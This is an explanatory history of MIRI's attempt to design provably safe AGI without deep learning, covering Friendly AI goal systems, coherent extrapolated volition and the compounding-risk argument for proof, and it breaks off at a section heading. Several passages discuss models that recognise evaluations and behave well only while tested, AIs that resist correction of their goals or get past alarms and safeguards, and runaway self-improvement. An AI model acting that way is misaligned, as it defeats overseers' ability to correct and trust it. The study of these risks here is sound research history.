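# Safe-by-construction AGI: the history of trying to build a safe general intelligence without deep learning

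## What building a safe mind from first principles means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers want to make AGI safe by building a capable system first, then searching it for dangerous behaviour and training that behaviour out. Others want to design the system so that safety follows from how its parts work together, much as an engineer calculates what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it. Such a system is called *safe by construction*.

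From 2000 on, a small group around the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, pursued a first-principles strategy for building safe AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading theorist, and his colleagues hoped to work out a theory of safe intelligence and build AGI from it without relying on deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

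In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) called the usual phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. The phrase implies that the system arrives from somewhere else, like an alien spaceship, and that safety researchers must then tame it. Russell mocked this approach with a story about aircraft makers who breed ever larger birds. In tests, the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders cannot show that the birds are safe, so they lobby Congress to abolish the rules.

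Testing does find faults, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that passing a limited set of trials is little guide to how a system will behave in the huge variety of situations it will meet in use. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only while the test lasts, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. In 2024 that was speculation about future systems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into text, and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was being evaluated without saying so. This is far from evidence of cheating, although a system would have to recognise a test in order to cheat on it.

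The leading AI companies have published little on building AI that is safe by design. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and classified two as "safety by design". Their count excludes the companies' unpublished research.

### How training produces a network

Deep learning is the training of large neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that takes in numbers encoding a text or a picture. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a simple curved function to the sum, and passes the answer to the next layer. The weights determine the network's output for a given input. A large network can have trillions of weights, and no one writes them by hand.

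Gradient descent finds a network's weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times the input. For the input 2, the trainer wants the output 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, and the error, the square of the shortfall, is 16. By calculus, the slope of the error at that point is −16, so raising *w* a little will lower the error. The training program raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size, say a twentieth, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28, and after enough steps it settles very close to 3. In symbols, each step replaces *w* with *w* − *η* · d*E*/d*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* sets the size of the step. Real training does this to every weight at once, over an enormous number of examples.

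Backpropagation looks obvious now, but it took years to find. Yudkowsky (2008) recounts the history in a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 had one layer of adjustable weights and could only sort examples that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that it therefore could not compute even the function "one or the other, but not both". Extra layers do not help if each one only multiplies and adds, because a chain of such layers is equivalent to a single one. Curved functions between the layers remove the limit, but then a weight deep inside the network affects the output by many routes, and nobody knew which way to adjust it. Backpropagation, which Yudkowsky dates to 1974, starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how the error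 changes as each weight changes.

A trained neural network has no line of code that states its goal, so a programmer can't remove the goal by deleting a line. People choose the network's layout, the training examples and the measure of error, but the measure of error is part of the training program, and only the weights remain after training. For a language model, the error at first measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of human writing. Russell argues that because the people who produced the writing had goals, a network that imitates them well is likely to end up with something resembling those goals. His example is the chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them, though no programmer had written in a wish to marry.

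Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, might offer a way to find the goal. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts, they found nothing of the kind. In 2023 they had some success matching concepts to combinations of neurons, but within two years different teams had produced different maps of the same network.

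The outlook may since have improved. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his figure for GPT-2 XL, an early language model, as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons; in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the whole network. His preliminary estimate for a newer model is near 90%, though thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing that figure directly with the 1.7%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the objection that matters most here: understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since the same neuron may play a different part in combination with others. A goal, if a network has one, presumably lies in such combinations, and no one can yet identify it by inspecting a large network. Anthropic's interpretability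 team long aimed at a full account of the mechanism, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it has turned towards work that can help within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring.

### Symbols, rules and the objection to both schools

In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, for an older kind of program that reasons with symbols and rules written by people. Such a program might store the fact Human(Socrates) and the rule that all humans are mortal, and from these derive Mortal(Socrates). If it has a goal, the goal is a readable line in the code, and a person can check each step from that goal to an action.

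The program is less readable than it looks. The word "Human" means something to the programmer, but the program would run identically if the symbol were G0025. Yudkowsky mocked such symbols as "suggestively named LISP tokens", after the programming language LISP. The rules also cover only the situations that somebody thought of in advance, and others come up in everyday life.

The first-principles strategy shared GOFAI's rejection of neural networks, but it was not a return to GOFAI. Yudkowsky had rejected both approaches before the Singularity Institute existed. In a mailing-list message, *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998), he called the two schools "flat wrong" and held that programmers would have to write thought by hand, with a great deal of work. This resembled GOFAI, but he wanted programmers to write different things. For instance, a program should contain the smaller operations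 from which analogies arise, such as noticing bonds between things and grouping them, rather than a symbol for "analogy". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a mind as many specialised processes that depend on one another, on five levels from code up to deliberation.

By 2008 he was arguing that GOFAI would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon, but that its failures were no evidence for neural networks, because the two were only two of many possible designs. One of his examples was Bayesian networks, which store probabilities and the links between them. They can learn from data, and mathematicians can prove them correct from the axioms of probability. Another was a walking robot, controlled by some twenty artificial neurons, that learned to run in about a minute. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders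 understood how the whole system worked.

So the objection was to building a mind without understanding it, not to learning, neurons or continuous numbers. A decade later, in an update on MIRI's research, Nate Soares (2018) still described a search for transparent parts of cognition "without being GOFAI". But a robot with twenty neurons is weak evidence that any understandable design could be generally intelligent.

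### Interval arithmetic: a guarantee that needs no testing

Interval arithmetic, a technique in numerical computing, is a small working example of safety by construction. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors can add up over a long calculation, and there is no way to tell from the result how wrong it is. Interval arithmetic, which *Towards verified numerical renormalization group calculations* (2018) credits to Ramon Moore in the 1960s, replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, with the true value somewhere between them.

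Every operation takes intervals and returns an interval that must contain the true result whenever the inputs contain the true values. For addition, [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]. A larger number always has a larger square root, so if a number lies in [4, 9], its root lies in [2, 3]. This argument covers every number in the range, so nobody has to test them individually. When a bound is not exact, the program rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, which makes the interval slightly too wide but ensures that it still contains every possible true result. To two decimal places, the root of [2, 3] is [1.41, 1.74].

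The rule also holds when operations are chained. If the root operation returns an interval that contains the true root, and addition keeps true values within its bounds, then a program that takes a root and adds something to it also returns an interval that contains the true result. The same is true of a program with a million such steps. "By construction" means that the guarantee for the whole program follows from a short argument about each operation.

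According to *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (2020), interval arithmetic takes more than twice as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, and switching the processor between rounding down and rounding up slows it further. Because nobody adopts the method for speed, Soares used it to illustrate safety research that would not also make AI more powerful.

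The bounds can also grow too wide to be useful, even though they remain correct. For example, if *x* lies in [4, 9], then *x* − *x* is 0, but interval subtraction treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated and returns [−5, 5]. *High-Order Continuous Geometrical Validity* (2024) observes that interval arithmetic keeps track of error but does not stop it from spreading. Exact fractions would avoid rounding, but they can be orders of magnitude slower than intervals. Programmers often have to rewrite a calculation to get useful bounds, rather than just add an interval library to an old program, so the guarantee affects the design from the beginning.

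It also doesn't cover some errors. If a faulty sensor reports a value in [4, 9] when the true value is 16, every operation can work correctly and the program will still return [2, 3], which doesn't contain the true root, 4.

### What any such guarantee needs

Proving anything about the square-root program required a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here, it was that the output interval contains the true root. The proof also required assuming that the input lies in [4, 9] and that the processor rounds in the direction the program specifies. For a system that acts, the assumptions must also include a *world model*, a formal description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. Finally, the program had to be simple enough for a person to reason about, operation by operation. When a proof is too long or too delicate to trust to a human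 reader, a computer can check it line by line. A machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification is called *formal verification*.

A program that fills a water tank brings in the surroundings:

| What the proof needs | In the tank example |
|---|---|
| Specification | The tank never overflows. |
| World model | Water enters at no more than 5 litres a second; the valve shuts within 2 seconds of the command; the gauge is accurate. |
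| Program | Give the command to shut the valve as soon as only 10 litres of room remain, and keep it shut. |

The proof takes one line. After the command, at most 5 × 2 = 10 litres can enter, and the tank has room for 10. If the world model is right, testing the tank can't make this conclusion any more certain. But if a storm raises the inflow to 8 litres a second, up to 16 litres can enter, and the tank may overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can also fail, because a program that never opens the valve meets it but leaves the town without water.

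A proof of safety holds only relative to its specification and its world model. More careful proving can't fix errors in either, so people have to judge by other means whether the model describes the world accurately and whether the specification captures what they want.

With deep learning, the program itself is hard to prove safe. A trained network is precisely defined arithmetic, but Delaney and colleagues note that researchers do not understand how such systems reason well enough to base a guarantee on that understanding. This is an obstacle for guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that seeks formal proofs that a system's risk stays below a set threshold. The first-principles strategy promised to remove the obstacle by starting from parts that people understood. It would still have needed the specification and the world model, which are enormous for a general intelligence. The tank's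 surroundings fit in one row of a table, while an AGI's would include people, markets and other machines.

Russell insists on proof, but he says plainly that the specification is hard to get right. A machine with a fixed objective can cause harm by doing exactly what it was asked, as in the story of King Midas. If told to stop climate change, it might remove the people who cause it. Russell considers "safe" too vague, and too dependent on context and culture, for anyone to prove. He would have developers prove narrower things, for example that a system will not copy itself without permission or break into other computers. He also suggests a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. Its specification is short, and it needs almost no world model because it can only produce true consequences of the premises people give it. A guarantee is plausible here because the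 system's task is so limited. The Singularity Institute set out to build a much less confined AI that would act in the open world and rewrite its own program as it went.

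## 2000–2004: Designing a self-improving AI by hand

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "Singularity" in its name is the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. The founders meant to build a *seed AI*, a program that understands its own source code well enough to rewrite itself into something smarter. Each new version would do the same until the program reached the limits of its hardware or was clever enough to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had described this idea on a mailing list in 1999.

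In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology might be able to destroy humanity by then and wanted a superintelligence to arrive first. He thought a mind was too complex for any one team to write on a realistic budget, so he planned for volunteers around the world to write the core program as open-source software, like Linux. Software companies would use it to debug and maintain their own code. Once the program became profitable, an industry would grow around it and improve it.

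Within a year of the founding he had dropped nearly all of this. He explained in a note at the top of the plan that a private team would now design the seed AI, without open source and perhaps without any industry, because a better understanding of the problem might let them manage with fewer resources. He had already announced in May 2000, when he released *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The institute had not yet written any code for the AI, so the estimated cost had fallen because of theory alone.

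### Why speed looked safe

At first Yudkowsky saw no need for a safety design. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do. He reconstructs his 1997 argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

The argument starts from the possibility that nothing matters. Let *p* be the probability that some outcomes are better than others. If none are, every action is worth 0, so the expected value of an action is *p* × (its value if something matters) + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is always 0, so it can't affect which action is best, and one may as well act as if life had a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so the best action is to build a mind that can. Anyone who objects that this mind would wipe out humanity must believe either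 that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, they have no grounds for objecting.

The algebra is valid, but the argument also depends on the superintelligence acting on the answer once it finds it. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind able to work out what people mean by "right" would necessarily do what is right. He had no reason to expect this of a machine. Even when he began working on *Friendly AI*, an AI designed to benefit people and to keep doing so as it changes itself, he treated the work as just a precaution.

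### The goal system of *Creating Friendly AI*

In September 2000 Yudkowsky took time off from his main design document to write a small companion paper on this precaution. The draft he announced the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), was 740 kilobytes long, compared with 360 for the rest of the design.

In the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he ruled out any scheme that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since neither would last, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. Safety therefore had to come from its goals. He also didn't want to tell it what to do in every situation. He imagined a country where two parties both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer to drive on. The rule "keep right" would build one party's guess into the machine, whereas a traffic controller with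 the goal of preventing accidents could find out which side is safer.

The goal system has a single *supergoal*, Friendliness, at the top. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of the book, everything else in the system is a belief or a decision. A *subgoal* is a belief that one thing leads to another, and all its value comes from the supergoal. Suppose the same traffic controller predicts that new road markings will keep cars to the right, that keeping right prevents accidents, and that preventing accidents is Friendly. The markings then become a subgoal. If the controller learns that keeping left is safer, the markings lose their value at once, without anyone having to delete a goal.

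Self-improvement is a subgoal too. The AI should want to become smarter only because it predicts that a smarter AI will do more Friendly things. It should likewise refuse to make itself less Friendly, because it can predict what an unFriendly version would do.

The supergoal is itself uncertain. The programmers give the AI hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and their later corrections count as evidence. To take invented numbers, suppose the controller is 90% sure that Friendly traffic control means preventing accidents and nothing else, so it halts all traffic. The programmers tell it that it has misunderstood. If they would say this 95% of the time when the hypothesis is false and 5% of the time when it is true, Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis a new probability of

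(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32,

and the controller has good reason to let the cars move again. If it had started at 100%, the same calculation would give 100% whatever the programmers said. It would also have a reason to stop them from changing its goal, because judged by that goal any change is for the worse.

Programmers could also correct subgoals. They might tell a young AI that keeping its reasoning readable leads to Friendly results, even if it couldn't yet see why. Yudkowsky called this a *programmer affirmation*. The AI would take their word for it at first, then rely on its own evidence once it had enough. But the programmers couldn't write in a subgoal and expect it to last, because a subgoal is a belief, and the AI would drop it if it learned the belief was false.

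Yudkowsky expected the programmers to get things wrong too, including their own morality. He wanted the AI to learn what lay behind their judgements, which he called *shapers*. These included principles, such as moral equality, and whatever had led the programmers to accept those principles. The AI could then guess how they would judge a new case and revise their mistakes. He also wanted it to look for errors in its own architecture. An early lesson could be as simple as seeing a programmer notice and correct a spelling mistake.

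Each safeguard had a deadline that depended on the AI's abilities. The uncertain supergoal had to be in place before the AI could resist changes to its goals or think of protecting them. The other safeguards had to be ready before there was even a remote chance of a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI improves itself well past human intelligence without significant further help from people. In case the programmers fell behind, Yudkowsky added a "controlled ascent", under which the AI would delay the takeoff at their request until they caught up.

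Much depends on the 5% and the 95%, which express how strongly the programmers' words count as evidence about Friendliness. An AI that has these numbers wrong will draw the wrong lesson from every correction. Confidence is another problem, because an AI that is 99.9% sure of its hypothesis drops only to about 98% after the same rebuke. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to outgrow its programmers' opinions eventually, but an AI that was confident and mistaken would change its mind just as little.

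Even so, he expected safety to be a small part of the work. In a mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go to general intelligence, 10% to self-improvement and 10% to Friendliness.

### From "three billiard balls" to "number"

For the 80%, Yudkowsky had a theory of the mind, which he set out in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and then in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. In the second, he blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He thought a mind was more like a body, which dies without its heart. He therefore thought programmers should build crude versions of all the parts, get them working together as a complete but imbecilic mind, and then improve it.

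*Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list message of August 2001, sets out the plan for building them. First, the parts work in isolation. Then they all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. Yudkowsky meant that the engineers decide in advance exactly which thought should occur, then debug the machinery until it does. The machinery has to be general, with no code written specially for that thought.

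After that the AI needs symbols. In his example, the programmers first write the symbol "three billiard balls" by hand. It matches the parts of a remembered example one to one with what the AI perceives. If every remembered ball pairs off with a ball on the table and none is left over, there are three. The symbol should also let the AI call up an example of three balls and apply the idea to a mental image. The programmers then work up to "number", and go back to delete what they wrote.

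| Milestone | What the message leaves open |
|---|---|
| Write "three billiard balls" by hand | How the AI stores a scene and picks out the balls in it |
| Extend it to "three sets of four billiard balls", and to other ways of perceiving quantity, such as counting | How the AI treats a group as a single thing, and how it connects counting with matching |
| Write "number" by hand | What "three" and "four" have in common, in a form that a program can use |
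| Delete "three billiard balls" and have the AI form it again, with the engineers arranging every step | What the steps are |
| Delete it and have the AI form it unaided, in a simulated world where the symbol is "obvious and useful" | How the AI notices that it lacks a symbol, and what makes one obvious |
| Have it go on from "three billiard balls" to "three" | How it drops the balls and keeps the quantity |
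| Have it form "number" unaided | Everything, except that this would be "extremely difficult" |

Deleting the symbol is sensible engineering. A handwritten symbol lets the engineers test whether the AI can use a concept, and since they know what the finished symbol looks like, they can tell how close the AI has come to forming it. But they would still have to invent the process that forms it, which is the hard part of learning, and the message contains no proposal for one. Yudkowsky pointed to *General Intelligence and Seed AI* for the matching operation, so the first row had more support than the others.

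Thoughts and deliberation also had milestones. Thoughts would begin as fixed patterns with a few blanks for symbols, about as expressive as "See Spot run", and eventually become as flexible as grammatical sentences. In deliberation, whatever the AI had in mind would trigger a thought, which would change what was in mind and trigger another thought. Yudkowsky guessed optimistically that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe before it had formed any symbols itself, once it had real sequences of thoughts, a handful of thought patterns and the symbols its programmers had written.

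Yudkowsky acknowledged that the message left out how memories form, how the AI retrieves them, how the senses work and how it tells facts from suppositions and goals, as well as "quite a few things" that had to come before the first milestone. Meanwhile, a separate process was to keep improving the AI's rules of thumb, as Eurisko had done. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote before he built Cyc, the best existing example of a seed AI.

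Yudkowsky wanted the structure of the safeguards complete by the time the AI began to rewrite itself in machine code, or earlier if it became creative in modelling itself. He expected a takeoff to come later, but wanted to assume, for safety's sake, that one could begin at any stage. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that ought to be sufficient for a takeoff, but not which of them were necessary, so the programmers could not tell how close one was.

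### Flare, and what anyone actually built

The institute did start one software project, a programming language called Flare. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch in July 2001, under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare was to store both programs and data as XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements, so that notes would be easy to attach. In an example from the Singularity Institute's guide for programmers (2001), one part of a program defines a person, Bob, and another part adds a note on his social status and his rank of captain. The first part doesn't encounter the note unless it looks for it, so neither part can interfere with the other. A program could also attach notes to a bare number or to another note, which was awkward in languages such as Python.

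Yudkowsky insisted that the AI's design did not depend on Flare, the programming language planned for it. Flare mattered because Flare programs would be able to easily modify other Flare programs, so the AI could examine and tinker with its own source code, according to the Singularity Institute's project page (2001). Samantha Atkins (2001), replying on the mailing list, could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to write something so sophisticated, because Flare used XML, which was designed for carrying data between systems. Flare did not yet exist when the institute published its guide. The team hoped to start coding it in late August and expected to have to begin the AI itself in Python.

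Flare seems never to have become a working language. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that even in late 2002 there was no AI to run. Every part of the design, from the uncertain supergoal to the billiard balls, existed only as text, so no experiment ever tested it.

### The change of mind

Yudkowsky took no comfort from the missing code, since he had fully intended to write and run it. By his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, what changed his mind was a science-fiction story he was trying to write, involving a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without thought or evolution. He was used to contrasting evolution with human intelligence, and this third example let him see that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an *optimization process*. Seen this way, an AI has a model that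 predicts the results of its actions and a function that scores those results, and the machinery will work with any scoring function, good or bad.

He then re-examined his 1997 goal system and concluded that it would certainly have wiped out humanity. It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of unused energy. This makes sense for a machine still searching for its purpose, since such tools help with almost any purpose.

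Yudkowsky places the realisation in late 2002, but *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final break in 2003, and he admits that he no longer remembers the order of events. He had planned to start coding as soon as the money came in, but he gave up that plan and began to say that he wasn't ready to write code. He found that this lost him a good deal of status among people who were trying to build AGI. He had previously argued that the race against nanotechnology justified acting on his best guess. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe", and he soon came to think that an AI that rewrites itself would need mathematical proof.

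Yudkowsky also came to doubt his theory of the mind. After he posted a draft of *Levels of Organization*, a reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked a lot like his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that engineers could not build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it while building it. He later called this an excuse. People who understand flight can build a flying machine without feathers, and if he could only imagine a mind with the human arrangement of parts, he probably did not understand why those parts worked. The objection challenges the main reason for designing a mind by hand, which was that its designers would understand it.

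### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a superintelligence would not find the right goal on its own, someone had to choose one for it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew and understood more.

Yudkowsky explained coherent extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his instructions but doesn't help him, because he guessed wrong. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's terms, is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone and to much harder questions. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. Under this proposal, the AI should act only where the wishes of these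 imagined versions of us agree.

A list of values would be shorter, but it would have the same fault as Fred's request for box A, because the people who write it may be mistaken about facts or morality. A simple value can also have results nobody wanted, as King Midas's wish did. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that learns to make humans smile fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. People also have wishes they would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a noble reason, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A list of what Fred wants today might include Steve's death, but an AI that followed his volition would disregard that wish, because Fred hopes to become a person who would be horrified by it.

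Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Across humanity, strong and clear wishes count for more than weak and muddled ones, so 10% of people might outweigh 60%. Stopping something takes less agreement than making it happen. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI should not urge cheesecake on anyone, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

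This is a very incomplete specification. The AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain and the world, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. Yudkowsky gave no formula for the complicated part, and he expected to replace the three measures once he had developed the theory further. He also said it would be hopeless to write it as an ordinary program, because only an AI that was already generally intelligent could learn to do it. So the goal that was supposed to make the AI safe could not be written down until most of the AI existed. Yudkowsky also raised a moral worry, that no one should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He replied that a genie needs different precautions from a human being.

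In 2004, he worried most about designing a framework for goals that would not lead to human extinction through an accident like the smiley faces. He thought this was harder than choosing the goal. He considered keeping a well-specified goal intact while the AI rewrote itself to be easier, and "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".

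## 2004–2013: The argument for proof and the first objections

By October 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought it would be easy to keep an AI's goal intact while the AI rewrote itself. He guessed that getting the goal right would be 10% of the work, and the other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the goal kept working as the AI improved itself. The guess appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the edited transcript of a meeting between MIRI and three critics: Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now the head of Anthropic.

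### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky's 2001 design had relied on the AI to refuse any change that would make it less Friendly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) compared this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. But an AI can refuse a bad change only if it correctly predicts what the change will do, and it might have to make a million changes in a row. The AI can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but after a mistaken change to its goals, it may not want to undo it.

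*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, questioned the strategy of the Singularity Institute (SI). Yudkowsky replied in the comments in 2013 that over "a billion modifications", any independent chance of corrupting the goals at each step adds up to a probability of about 1.

If each change has a chance *p* of corrupting the goals, the goals survive one change with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that they fail somewhere along the way is therefore

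1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*).

Yudkowsky gave no figure for *p*, but the formula shows how small it would have to be:

| Risk per change | Total risk after a million changes | Total risk after a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 63% | practically 100% |

Testing could hardly establish risks this small. After *N* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the risk per trial is below about 3/*N*. To show that it is below 1 in 100 billion, they would need 300 billion successful trials, 300 times as many as the changes the AI would ever make.

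A proof could avoid this because, as with interval arithmetic, one argument would cover every change. Suppose the AI accepts a change only if it can prove that the change preserves its goals, and there is a 1% chance that its designers made a mistake in this method. The risk from that mistake is at most 1%, whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. Yudkowsky claimed that failure was practically certain without something like proof, though he did not claim that proof would make an AI perfectly safe.

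He thought such a proof might be possible because a computer chip is almost perfectly predictable, unlike the world outside. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to guarantee only what the AI would try to do. An engineer inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could check that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, but nobody could tell from inspecting it that it would beat Garry Kasparov. Similarly, an AI would have to deal with the world in probabilities, and its designers would try to prove that it handled them properly.

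### Many changes, independent risks and no repair

The calculation depends on a huge number of risky changes. Yudkowsky's billion was a guess, like the million in 2010, and he did not think every part of an AI was equally dangerous. He told the visitors in 2013 that he would be happy to give a Friendly AI a vision system that learned from statistics, as long as it only supplied beliefs. He worried about the parts that choose actions or rewrite the AI. If only 10,000 changes affected those parts, and each carried a risk of one in a billion, the total risk would be 1 in 100,000.

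There might also be no long series of rewrites. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) pointed out that the idea of a self-improving program had so far led to few "explosions" in software. He expected that any program able to improve itself in the relevant way would already be a powerful AGI, which people could use before it rewrote anything.

The argument works with a weaker assumption than independence. The total risk also approaches 1 if the risk per change varies, provided it doesn't shrink too quickly. But it might shrink quickly, because a smarter AI should be better at checking its own work. If the risk starts at one in a billion and halves after every 10,000 changes, the total never exceeds 1 in 50,000, however many changes the AI makes. Yudkowsky feared that the risk would instead rise as the AI became superintelligent and met conditions its makers had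 never been able to test, but neither side had data on this.

The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs the damage. Yudkowsky assumed this because he thought an AI's observations would correct its false beliefs but not its bad goals. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon find out that it is wrong, but if a tenth of its goals change, nothing it observes will reveal the error. Steinhardt objected that an AI might have to work out its goals from evidence about people, so new evidence could correct them too. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, but only if programmers deliberately built it in, as he had tried to do in 2001 with the uncertain supergoal.

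People could also do the repairs. If they caught and reversed 99% of the corrupted changes, the 63% in the table would fall to about 1%. A commenter on Fox and Sotala's essay suggested several layers of security, so that a single error would not be fatal. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a last resort. He thought that if one went off, the programmers should abandon the whole approach, and that patching the AI and carrying on would be suicidal. The alarm would also have to survive the AI's rewriting of its own code, so the AI would need goals under which it preferred being stopped to continuing, and nobody knew how to write them.

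Another commenter doubted that layers of safeguards would help much. Two alarms that each miss 10% of failures will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. But a mind far cleverer than its makers might find one trick that gets past both.

So the argument for proof is strong if an AI rewrites itself too fast and too cleverly for anyone to check, but much weaker if the AI improves in a few large steps and people can examine each one.

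### Could anyone prove an AI friendly?

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the institute had helped to fund in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. By 2010 some of the institute's supporters were telling him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everyone. He answered that October in a blog essay that the technology think tank IEET also published.

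Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could do this, but he had never seen a clear argument that it was likely. He also doubted that the proof was feasible, because nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of safety into a goal precise enough for a theorem. He thought an AI would learn human values best by spending time with people, since people understand their values largely through experience and feeling, but that kind of learning doesn't come with guarantees.

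His other main doubt was about computing power. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to run. He suspected that any general intelligence on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

The Deep Blue example partly answers this, because a program can make moves that nobody foresees while its aim stays fixed and easy to understand. The example doesn't help if the aim itself is also unpredictable. It also doesn't address Goertzel's first doubt, because safety is harder to define than winning at chess.

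Goertzel wanted to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their behaviour. Once people had a theory based on experiments, they could decide whether to go further. This plan would be reckless if an artificial toddler might turn itself into a superintelligence overnight, but Goertzel expected no such leap until an AGI had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he thought progress to that level would be fairly gradual.

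Karnofsky then supposed that the institute had built an AGI and had a formal argument that it was Friendly, which a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, as proofs in cryptography often do (a comparison he took from a comment by Wei Dai). It might be correct but use the wrong definition of safety. Or the AGI might misunderstand the world in a way that showed only after it had changed its surroundings.

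Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. He based it on his sense that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. His objection is still a problem for Yudkowsky. A proof can stop risks from accumulating over a billion changes, but it may prove the wrong thing from the start, and no one had a way to measure that risk.

### Fox and Sotala: who would finish first?

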